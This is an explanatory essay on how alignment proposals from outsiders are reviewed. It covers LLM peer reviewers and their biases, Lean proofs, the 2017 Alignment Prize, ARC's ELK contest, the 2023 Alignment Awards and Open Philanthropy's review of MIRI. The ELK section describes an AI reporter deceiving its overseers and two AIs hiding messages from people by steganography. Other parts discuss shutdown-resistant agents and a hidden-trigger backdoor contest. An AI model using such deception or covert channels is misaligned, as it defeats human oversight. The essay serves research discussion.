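For AAAI's 2026 conference, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues generated a clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers, at under $1 a paper (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). These reviews gave no scores and did not replace human reviewers. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for focusing too much on minor issues and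 for making technical errors of their own.

About 47% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions of the reviews, so it doesn't show how often the AI was right. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in 120 published papers, and their system found considerably more of them than the same kind of model did with a single prompt.

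The most frequent complaint in written comments was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. That is discouraging for anyone with an unconventional proposal, because a reviewer can find every algebra mistake in it and still not know whether its premise is worth pursuing.

Models have done worse when researchers asked them for a score. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review papers from recent conferences. On ICLR's ten-point scale it gave nearly everything a 6 or a 7, whatever human reviewers had thought, which would make it useless as a first reader. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans, so the choice of model matters a lot.

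GPT-4o is also an old model. The Alignment Journal's founders describe an early comparison by The Unjournal, using a few dozen papers, in which ratings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but it is enough to make GPT-4o's failure a poor guide to what current models can do.

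### Do models have favourites?

One worry is that AI reviewers favour AI-written work. Sharma and colleagues, who collected data on 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, think this apparent preference arises because AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. At ICLR, reviewers who used an LLM scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this 0.38-point difference shrank to about 0.1, which could be chance.

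Other tests do find favouritism. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human ones. The researchers showed the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps to 13 people with graduate training, without saying which papers were AI-written. These people preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. Because these pairs were the most extreme, human and AI reviewers probably disagree less in ordinary cases.

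More capable models may still prefer their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

An outsider who lets a chatbot rewrite a proposal may raise its score with an AI reviewer, but may also get it rejected by LessWrong's filter.

Models can also favour prestigious authors and institutions. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, repeatedly gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten papers under invented names, with affiliations at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known state universities. The papers got lower quality scores in every field when attributed to the little-known universities, though the effects on recommendations to reject were smaller and mostly uncertain. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several other studies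 in which models favoured elite institutions and prominent authors. All the invented authors in the audit had a university affiliation, so it doesn't show how a model would treat someone like Tom, who has none.

Removing the author's name is an obvious remedy and is easy to do when asking a chatbot for an opinion. It helps less when the work is well known. Before the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers without being told.

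### What the Alignment Journal plans to automate

The Alignment Journal's founders intend to use LLMs mainly for tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to spot. Their priority is finding reviewers, since an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds. Conventional matching software relies heavily on citations, so it can fail to connect two groups that study the same thing under different names. An LLM might identify Ruth's essay as being about corrigibility even though she never uses the word. Finding reviewers looks like the use of AI in this section most likely to help outsiders.

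The founders also want an LLM to check new submissions for faults that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical error or a standard counterargument that the author ignored. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers immediately. Authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

Reviewers may also get a report from a specialised AI service, which costs about $30 a paper, but only after submitting their own, so that the AI's opinion doesn't influence theirs. If software flagged a paper as AI-written, the editor would look at it more closely but would not reject it for that reason.

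### What a machine-checked proof settles

For mathematical claims, reviewers can use computer-checked proofs, which are more reliable than an AI's opinion. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Writing Lean used to take specialist skill, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts in this kind of checking, say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

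On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Chen (2026) says in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that they fall into 372 families of results. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Lean is very good at catching such errors, but none of the three came with Lean code.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, explains that a reader still has to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a properly written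 statement and would reject only an attempted proof.

About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not include the paper's main result. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary. Someone also has to run the code, and when Anthropic produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the post's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to check that they compiled.

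Now suppose Tom's chatbot writes him a safety theorem. Let $h_t$ be the system's harm score at step $t$, and let $L$ be the highest safe score. If the score starts at or below $L$ and never rises, it stays at or below $L$:

$$h_0\le L\ \text{ and }\ h_{t+1}\le h_t\ \text{for every } t\ \Longrightarrow\ h_t\le L\ \text{for every } t$$

This is true, and Lean would verify it, but the proof would hold whatever $h_t$ measured. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not that Tom's score measures harm or that a real AI system would keep that score from rising. Tom has assumed both, although they are the difficult parts of the proposal.

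The assumptions of a less trivial theorem would be harder to spot. Xena gives the example of a machine-checked proof of a famous classification theorem, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Mathematicians at least agree on what those definitions should be, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm. Still, a machine-checked proof would let Tom's reviewer skip the proof and go straight to the definition of $h_t$.

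### Does it matter that an AI wrote it?

AI models can now write correct proofs of new theorems, so AI authorship no longer shows that a proposal is worthless. They can also do competent research outside mathematics. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports a study in which 900 AI agents produced rigorous research, although it was less novel than human work and the agents still needed human guidance. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for its own employees.

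AI authorship is still some evidence of low quality. In one sample of ICLR papers, Sharma and colleagues found 173 AI-assisted papers that a human reviewer had rated 3 or below and 29 that a reviewer had rated 8 or above. That is about six weak papers for every strong one, compared with about two to one among the other papers. The ratio may well be worse among unsolicited proposals from people in Tom's position. A busy reader could reasonably use AI authorship to decide what to read first, but a reviewer who rejects a proposal on its merits still has to find something wrong with the argument.

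## What happened when prizes invited proposals from anyone?

Between 2017 and 2023, three contests open to anyone offered money for ideas about alignment. Each had judges who knew the field and had agreed to read the entries, which outsiders can rarely count on elsewhere. The first two ended before ChatGPT was released, so their judges read entries that people had written themselves.

### An open question

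In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on LessWrong, offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning smarter-than-human AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and had the final say on winners. Under the rules in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017), an entry could be technical, philosophical or strategic and of any length, provided it was new and public, and the judging would be subjective. When someone who already worked on alignment asked whether to stay out and leave the prize to others, the organisers said to enter.

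Outsiders did enter, but neither of the two entries described here won. "Raising Moral AI" proposed filling a simulated world with AI agents, watching for a long time how they treated one another, and bringing the best of them into our world. The author hoped for "Someone on the level of Gandhi". The proposal has a good deal in common with *Moti's Journey*, which came more than eight years earlier. Another entry proposed replacing maximising with homeostasis, the way a body holds its temperature steady.

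People who entered early could get feedback, and one organiser sent much the same reply so often that he published it. He thought too many proposals relied on qualities like empathy and respect, which we recognise in people but don't know how to build. He compared this to building a bridge out of blocks that lie on the far bank. Training a neural network to imitate empathy wouldn't help, because an imitation can pass many tests and still behave well for the wrong reasons. This objection is strong against the simulated Gandhi but weaker against something as simple as Zibulevsky's security variable.

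The first round drew over 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano raised the payout to $15,000 and split it among six people (*Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, 2018). Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came first with a classification of the ways that optimising a stand-in for the real goal can go wrong. He said that a fifth of it had been in his drafts for months and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Two of the winners had no affiliation. One of them, John Maxwell, got $2,000 even though the judges wrote that they "aren't fans" of his overall proposal, because they liked the philosophical ideas that came with it.

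After that, the number of entries fell. LessWrong's page on the prize lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 for the four rounds. The organisers lengthened the fourth round to nearly six months because entries had dropped (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), but it still drew the fewest. It also paid the most, $20,000 of the $60,000 total, so low prize money in that round can't explain the decline.

The organisers ended the prize in early 2019, saying that participation had fallen too far to justify continuing it in its current form. When readers pressed one of them for fuller reasons, he said he thought nobody would do good safety work for a mere chance at $5,000. He considered prestige a better incentive, but the prize lost prestige as entries fell. He thought a much bigger prize would mostly attract bad entries, and he added that running a project that didn't grow wasn't fun. Some readers who hadn't entered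 said the winning work looked too polished to compete with.

The prize was open to anyone, but it went mostly to people already working on alignment. One reader reviewed the awards and concluded that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that let them concentrate on it. Alexander Turner, who won in the third and fourth rounds, partly disagreed. During the third round, he had been taking courses and doing research on molecule design, and had developed his alignment idea in his spare time, working perhaps five to ten hours a week.

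Whether that matters depends on what the prize was for. First prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and a reader asked what was gained by rewarding work that was obviously already under way. Someone writing as the funder, presumably Christiano, replied that if winners had to show they wouldn't have done the work anyway, they would all have to pretend, and that he would rather live in a world where good alignment work reliably earned money. Rewarding good work on those terms seems right as a way to support a field, but it does little for someone who needs a reason to start. By the end, one organiser had come to think that beginners need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring would work better than a competition.

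### The diamond in the vault

Christiano had founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and his next contest was about a single problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained the problem with a story about a diamond.

An AI system runs the locks and alarms of a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. But in some plans, a thief takes the diamond and a picture of it is stuck in front of the lens, so the video looks just as good. The predictor must have represented the theft, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out.

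The obvious approach is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can only mark its answers in cases they understand, so they train it on those and hope it also answers correctly in the rest. But two very different reporters would score perfectly in training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms, while a *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. In the easy cases the person is right, so the answers match. With the picture in front of the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people marking the answers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the direct translator.

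### Review by counterexample

ARC judged entries by counterexample review, in which a reviewer describes a case where a proposal would fail and the author tries to repair the proposal. Christiano and colleagues present this as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works in it, and a bad reporter that the training could produce there. The builder may then argue that the breaker's world makes no sense, or try to think of a better proposal.

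The breaker needs only one consistent story of failure, even an unlikely one, because ARC wanted a method that would work however AI systems turned out. But in that story the reporter's answer has to be plainly wrong, not borderline, and the model has to understand the question and have the right answer available.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples ARC already had and offered $5,000 for any proposal that forced it to find a new one. A proposal would earn $50,000 if ARC hadn't considered it and it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Staff also offered help that was unusually generous for outsiders, saying they would try to answer every clarifying question, however "dumb", and would tell people who sent a rough outline whether it was on track.

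Sixteen of the winning people and teams proposed the same basic idea of training a reporter that is useful to another AI. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* examines this idea over two rounds of the game.

1. The builder notices that the human simulator throws information away, since its answers reflect only what a viewer would conclude. So a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns reward when the guesses are good. A direct translator should do well at this, because its answers describe what really happened.
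2. The breaker replies with steganography, which means hiding a message in an innocent text. There are many ways to write that the diamond is safe, and the two AIs can settle on a meaning for each. With just two wordings for each of 20 answers, a reporter could send any of $2^{20}$ messages, about a million, without telling people anything true about the theft.
3. The builder strips out the wording, for instance by allowing only "yes" or "no", and requires the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter can no longer make up each answer separately.
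4. The breaker has the reporter make up an entire consistent history. Many histories fit the same video, and the choice among them can carry the message. ARC's simplest example is whatever is happening on the dark side of the moon, which no other answer depends on. The builder can ban irrelevant questions, but the video also leaves relevant ones open, including whether anybody tampered with the camera. The reporter gives whichever answer encodes its message best.

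ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do step 4 with a realistic amount of computation. It had to assume this was possible, which it called "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption", so it paid full prizes to proposals that reached step 4. Entrants whose proposals failed at step 2 got an honourable mention and $1,000, at least $4,000 less than they would have received if they had anticipated one objection.

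The largest award in the contest, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, the only person listed in the results for a different idea, which was that training might penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has hardly changed. For example, a thief might put up a fake screen a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up unseen between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the last two attempts, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can completely change what it says about the world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

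This kind of review suits outsiders because the author learns exactly what went wrong, and a stranger can check the reasoning without trusting the judge. A breaker would have needed only one line to show Tom, the retired engineer with the harm score, that a system can lower its score by interfering with whatever measures harm. Tom would then have had a real problem to work on several months sooner.

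But losing the game is weak evidence that a method would fail in practice. ARC itself said its failure cases might never come up. One reader thought that requiring success in every possible world ruled out the most promising approaches, because a solution would have to depend on some facts about how the models are built.

The judges could also misread an entry. An anonymous entrant, P, who had won $10,000, wrote after the results that nobody had given a counterexample to P's fifth proposal, which had received only an honourable mention, worth $1,000. A reviewer from ARC supplied one, P disputed it, and after several long exchanges it emerged that the reviewer had been looking at P's second proposal. The reviewer then read the fifth, found it more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, and could only sketch a new counterexample.

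The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won $50,000. ARC wrote that several entries had "perspectives, tricks, or counterexamples that were new to us", but that most explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. Perhaps there are only a few natural ideas about this problem. But entrants had also just read a long report full of ARC's own strategies, which would tend to lead them to similar ideas.

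The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that it had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and had made "plenty of mistakes" that it had no time to correct. It published the winners' names without their occupations, so it is hard to count the outsiders among them, though several were certainly not outsiders. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 in the first batch if he had not sat on ARC's board. John Maxwell, one of the 2018 winners, won again.

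### Two problems and a panel

The AI Alignment Awards, which announced their winners in 2023, were narrower than the first contest but looser than ARC's. The awards were for progress on either of two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. The other was corrigibility, particularly getting an agent to accept shutdown.

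There were 118 submissions. Under the rules, about ten students would grade them without seeing the authors' names and pass those scoring 85 or more to about five senior researchers. The organisers eventually thanked four student graders and three senior judges. Blind grading helps unknown authors, but screening by students may not help unconventional ones, because giving a high mark to something strange takes some confidence, and the senior judges would never see what the students rejected.

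Some machine-learning researchers disliked the arrangement. They warned that academics would think poorly of a prize that offered a lot of money but had no precise criteria and only a few judges, all from one part of the field. The organisers replied that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough to set precise criteria.

Seven entries won between $5,000 and $16,000, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley took the largest prize for work on the shutdown problem. Thane Ruthenis, who had also won in ARC's contest, received $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralisation. The judge John Wentworth wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. He called the idea in Paul de Font-Reaulx's paper on the structure of human values, which won $5,000, "interesting and novel-to-me", but complained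 that the paper had little technical development. Richard Ngo, another judge, called one winning entry "rough" but liked its high-level ideas. These judges were clearly willing to reward a good understanding of the problem even when the solution didn't work.

Maximilian Snyder's entry, which won $11,000, shows that a useful contribution can be small. It considers two conditions that sound reasonable for an agent that shouldn't care whether people shut it down. First, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one that serves its goal better on average. Second, if one action serves the goal better both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer that action, regardless of how each action affects the chance of shutdown. Snyder proved that no agent can satisfy both conditions without having circular preferences, such as preferring A to B,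 B to C, and C to A.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Goal score if shut down | Goal score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The second condition means the agent prefers A to B, since 1 is greater than 0 and 11 is greater than 10. The first means it prefers B to C, because shutdown is equally likely with both and 9 is greater than 2. The agent also prefers C to D by the second condition, and D to A by the first. So it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and has no best choice.

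Anyone can check this result by hand, regardless of who wrote it. Nate Soares, the third senior judge, praised it as "a fairly minimal impossibility result" and expected it to help in analysing other people's proposals, by identifying which of the two conditions each one fails to meet.

### What the money bought

| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry | Average main prize |
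|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | about 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $600 | $3,500 |
| ELK | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | $1,400 | $7,800 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | about $66,000 | $560 | $8,700 |

These figures leave out the judges' time, which was probably the scarcer resource. If ARC's staff spent two hours on each proposal, which is only a guess, the total was nearly 400 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person.

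The cost of a useful idea is harder to estimate, because no organiser has published a list of the ideas it went on to use. ARC's "several" is the nearest thing to a count. If it means five to ten entries with something new in them, each cost $27,000 to $55,000 in prize money. ARC was also paying people to learn the problem, as it said in the rules. A footnote to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* later described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". If teaching was part of the purpose, a fairer measure would be how many entrants went on to do good alignment work, but nobody seems to have counted them.

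### Does a sharper question help?

Setting a specific problem helps the judges a great deal. In the 2017 contest, they had to compare a classification of errors with a proposal involving a simulated Gandhi. In ARC's contest, they could check whether a known counterexample broke a proposal and tell unsuccessful entrants which one did.

Setting a specific question excludes people who would answer a different one. After the ELK results, a reader asked whether anyone had thought of putting a lava lamp and a clock in the camera's view, to catch a thief who plays back old footage. A security engineer might start there, but ARC had stipulated a system clever enough to defeat any sensor, so entries about better sensors couldn't win. A regulator might start by arguing, roughly, that nobody should build a vault like this, but that couldn't win either. Christiano and colleagues had considered that reply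 and set it aside because other people might build such systems anyway. *Moti's Journey* would have been eligible in 2017, but it didn't address the question set in 2022.

In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and a solution is easy to verify. He doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and is more hopeful about prizes for hardware that verifies how people use computing power.

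ARC's 2026 contest with the competition platform AIcrowd went as far towards easy verification as a contest can. Entrants wrote a program that receives a randomly generated neural network and estimates its average output over random inputs. The plain way is to run the network many times and take the average. ARC hoped that people would beat this by working from the network's internal numbers, because a capable AI might behave well in every test that anyone thinks to run, and researchers would like to learn about rare behaviour without waiting to see it. AIcrowd gives the score on each network as

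$$s=\text{error}\times\max\left(0.5,\ \frac{C}{B}\right)$$

where $C$ is the computation used, $B$ is the budget, and a lower score is better. At the same error, a program that uses half its budget gets half the score of one that uses all of it, and saving more than that earns nothing. The final ranking uses networks that no entrant has seen.

In this contest, a self-taught programmer with no contacts competes on equal terms with a professor, and both may use LLMs as much as they like. Ruth, the philosopher with the essay on promises, can't enter. The score also doesn't show whether methods for random networks will carry over to trained ones, though ARC says it is betting that they will. ARC left some room for judgement by setting aside $20,000 of the planned $100,000 in prizes for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* warn that it is less interested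 in "opaque LLM-optimized code". Submissions closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), four weeks later than first planned.

Other recent contests have set defined tasks. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), on working out what happens inside AI models, accepted entries from anyone until 25 October. OscarD mentions that the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. No open call for whole proposals, like the one in 2017, seems to have run in 2025 or 2026. Peter Gebauer sought funding for a similar call in *contest for better agi safety plans*, with prizes for entrants and fees for judges, but it is unclear whether it went ahead.

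A commenter on OscarD's essay has become less enthusiastic about essay prizes. The commenter thinks that people who like prizes overrate a big pot of money and underrate the dull work of seeking out possible entrants, making it easy to take part and replying quickly.

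## What happened when academics reviewed a research programme from outside academia?

Paul Christiano, who funded the 2017 prize, had helped to judge a much bigger body of unusual work in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, was deciding whether to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most computer scientists considered MIRI an outsider, although according to Holtman, a MIRI speaker had dismissed outsiders' solutions as trivially failing.

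MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote for the public about the dangers of smarter-than-human machines and helped run the Singularity Summit, a conference held from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics. Its staff worked on AI safety full time, so their papers weren't outside proposals in the strict sense. But MIRI was not part of academia, and only one of its researchers, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

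MIRI's main programme, Agent Foundations, studied how an ideal reasoner would think and decide. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The staff imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for parts of designing a safe AI that they still wouldn't know how to do. This work fell between academic subjects, and Open Philanthropy thought few people clearly had the background to judge it. Many people who worried about AI risk couldn't follow the proofs, and a logician who could check them might have no view on the risk.

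### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. This also kept out older papers that Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, might have worked on. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Four of the results were written up as papers, and two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

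The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential and existed only as a presentation, so no external reviewer saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard the presentation and reviewed the result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its programme would make AI safer. Finally, the advisers and the people making the grant decision met for a day to compare impressions.

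Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewers only whether the arguments were sound and new, how hard the results were to get, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning. It left the question of AI risk to its own advisers, who knew the subject better but weren't neutral. All four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda much closer to ordinary machine learning.

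### Two of the papers

Suppose a program can install new versions of itself, but only after proving that the new version will never overwrite a certain file. The new version will do the same when it installs the next one, so the old version has to rely on the new version's proofs. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The program therefore can't simply certify a successor that uses the same logical system.

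*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, gets round this by making each successor a little weaker. A program that starts with ten extra assumptions, each that an extremely large set exists, can trust one that has nine, which can trust one that has eight. The chain can be as long as you like, but you have to choose its length at the start. Fallenstein and Kumar built this in HOL, a logic used, like Lean, to check proofs by computer.

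*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the answer to question $n$ arrives after a delay of $e^n$ steps, after a million steps the forecaster has seen only 13 answers.

Standard forecasting methods combine the predictions of a group of tipsters, giving more weight to those with better records. This can fail badly when answers arrive late. Suppose one coin toss settles the answers to a thousand questions in a row, and the forecaster sees none of them until the end. If the coin lands heads, the tipster who always says "heads" is credited with a thousand correct answers, and the forecaster trusts that tipster on the next thousand questions, even though they depend on a new toss. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this mistake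 and eventually predicts as well as the best tipster, provided that one tipster always makes the best prediction the available evidence allows.

### Was it good work?

Overall, the reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of the HOL paper. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the HOL paper's external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had yet used the method on a real self-updating program.

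The paper on delays did much worse. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in the proof MIRI had published. The second estimate seems more believable, since getting the proof right had taken more than a day or two. Taylor later posted clarifications, and Soares conceded that the original had been "a bit lax".

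That reviewer also asked why the authors had ignored the simplest standard method, which weights tipsters by their records. Soares replied that they had designed the coin example to show how this method fails. The reviewer had the stronger case on notation, because the authors had reinvented an existing framework and described it less clearly. Soares admitted that they "aren't natives to this subfield".

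A third paper, *Inductive Coherence*, is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. For example, you might give a 10% chance that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. The probabilities for all ten possible digits should add up to 100%, because exactly one digit is right. The paper gives an algorithm whose probabilities satisfy such logical relations more closely the longer it runs.

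One reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. If that means $2^{2^n}$ steps, then for $n=10$ the number of steps has 309 digits. Soares answered that earlier theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress. The reviewer wanted a theory that would help a real decision-maker with limited time, while MIRI wanted to know whether such an algorithm was possible in principle. Both goals were reasonable, but an author pursuing the second should say so on the first page.

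Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison is harsh, but it covers only a few papers, chosen partly to show what newer staff could do. Open Philanthropy's advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. For example, a supervisor who knew the field would have prevented the trouble with notation by pointing the authors to the existing framework early on.

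### Would it make AI safer?

One adviser thought the HOL paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected future AI systems to use logic when it helped, but not to run on formal proofs. Another adviser was also sceptical, but considered the paper about as promising as other safety research, most of which was speculative too.

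The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that condition looks much closer to being met, and today's leading systems are neural networks.

Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but said MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for describing claims about computer programs. He expected practical systems to use rules of thumb, but argued that those rules probably wouldn't work if they approximated a method that didn't work. He traced the disagreement to two other questions, which were how hard it is to make an AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could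 change which kind of AI came first. Nobody could settle either question by checking the proofs, so no set of papers on logic would probably have won the advisers over.

### Why fund it anyway?

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, and said one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million.

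Part of the reason was that it doubted its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Perhaps the work looks better to people who understand the problem more deeply. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people tend to think well of research programmes they have worked on.

Open Philanthropy's other reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since at least 2001, when few others were. Funding it would bring more people into a small field and support an unusual way of thinking. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they should get something for it. But Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had made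 mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment.

The grant was a sensible hedge, but it isn't much of a precedent for other outsiders. Tom, the engineer with the harm score, has no fifteen-year record of raising the alarm, so a funder with the same doubts about his work would have less reason to fund him.

### Predicting a bad review

Before the reviews went out, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict the outcome and say which results should count as meaningful. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviews.

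| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly sound, not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Negative, with gaps in the proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* (an unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strong praise |

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and mostly in line with his predictions, which he had made with low confidence. But he had given only a 10% chance to the praise that the best-received paper got. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but one reviewer said the proof as written didn't establish it.

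How much should a bad review count if the author predicted it? MIRI had said that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, a bad review tells us very little. Suppose we start by giving MIRI's work a 50% chance of being valuable. Suppose also that a reviewer would dislike valuable work 80% of the time and worthless work 95% of the time. These numbers are invented. After one bad review, the chance that the work is valuable is

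$$\frac{0.5\times 0.80}{0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 46\%$$

The bad review barely changes the chance that the work is valuable. A good review would raise it to 80%, because valuable work gets a good review 20% of the time and worthless work only 5%.

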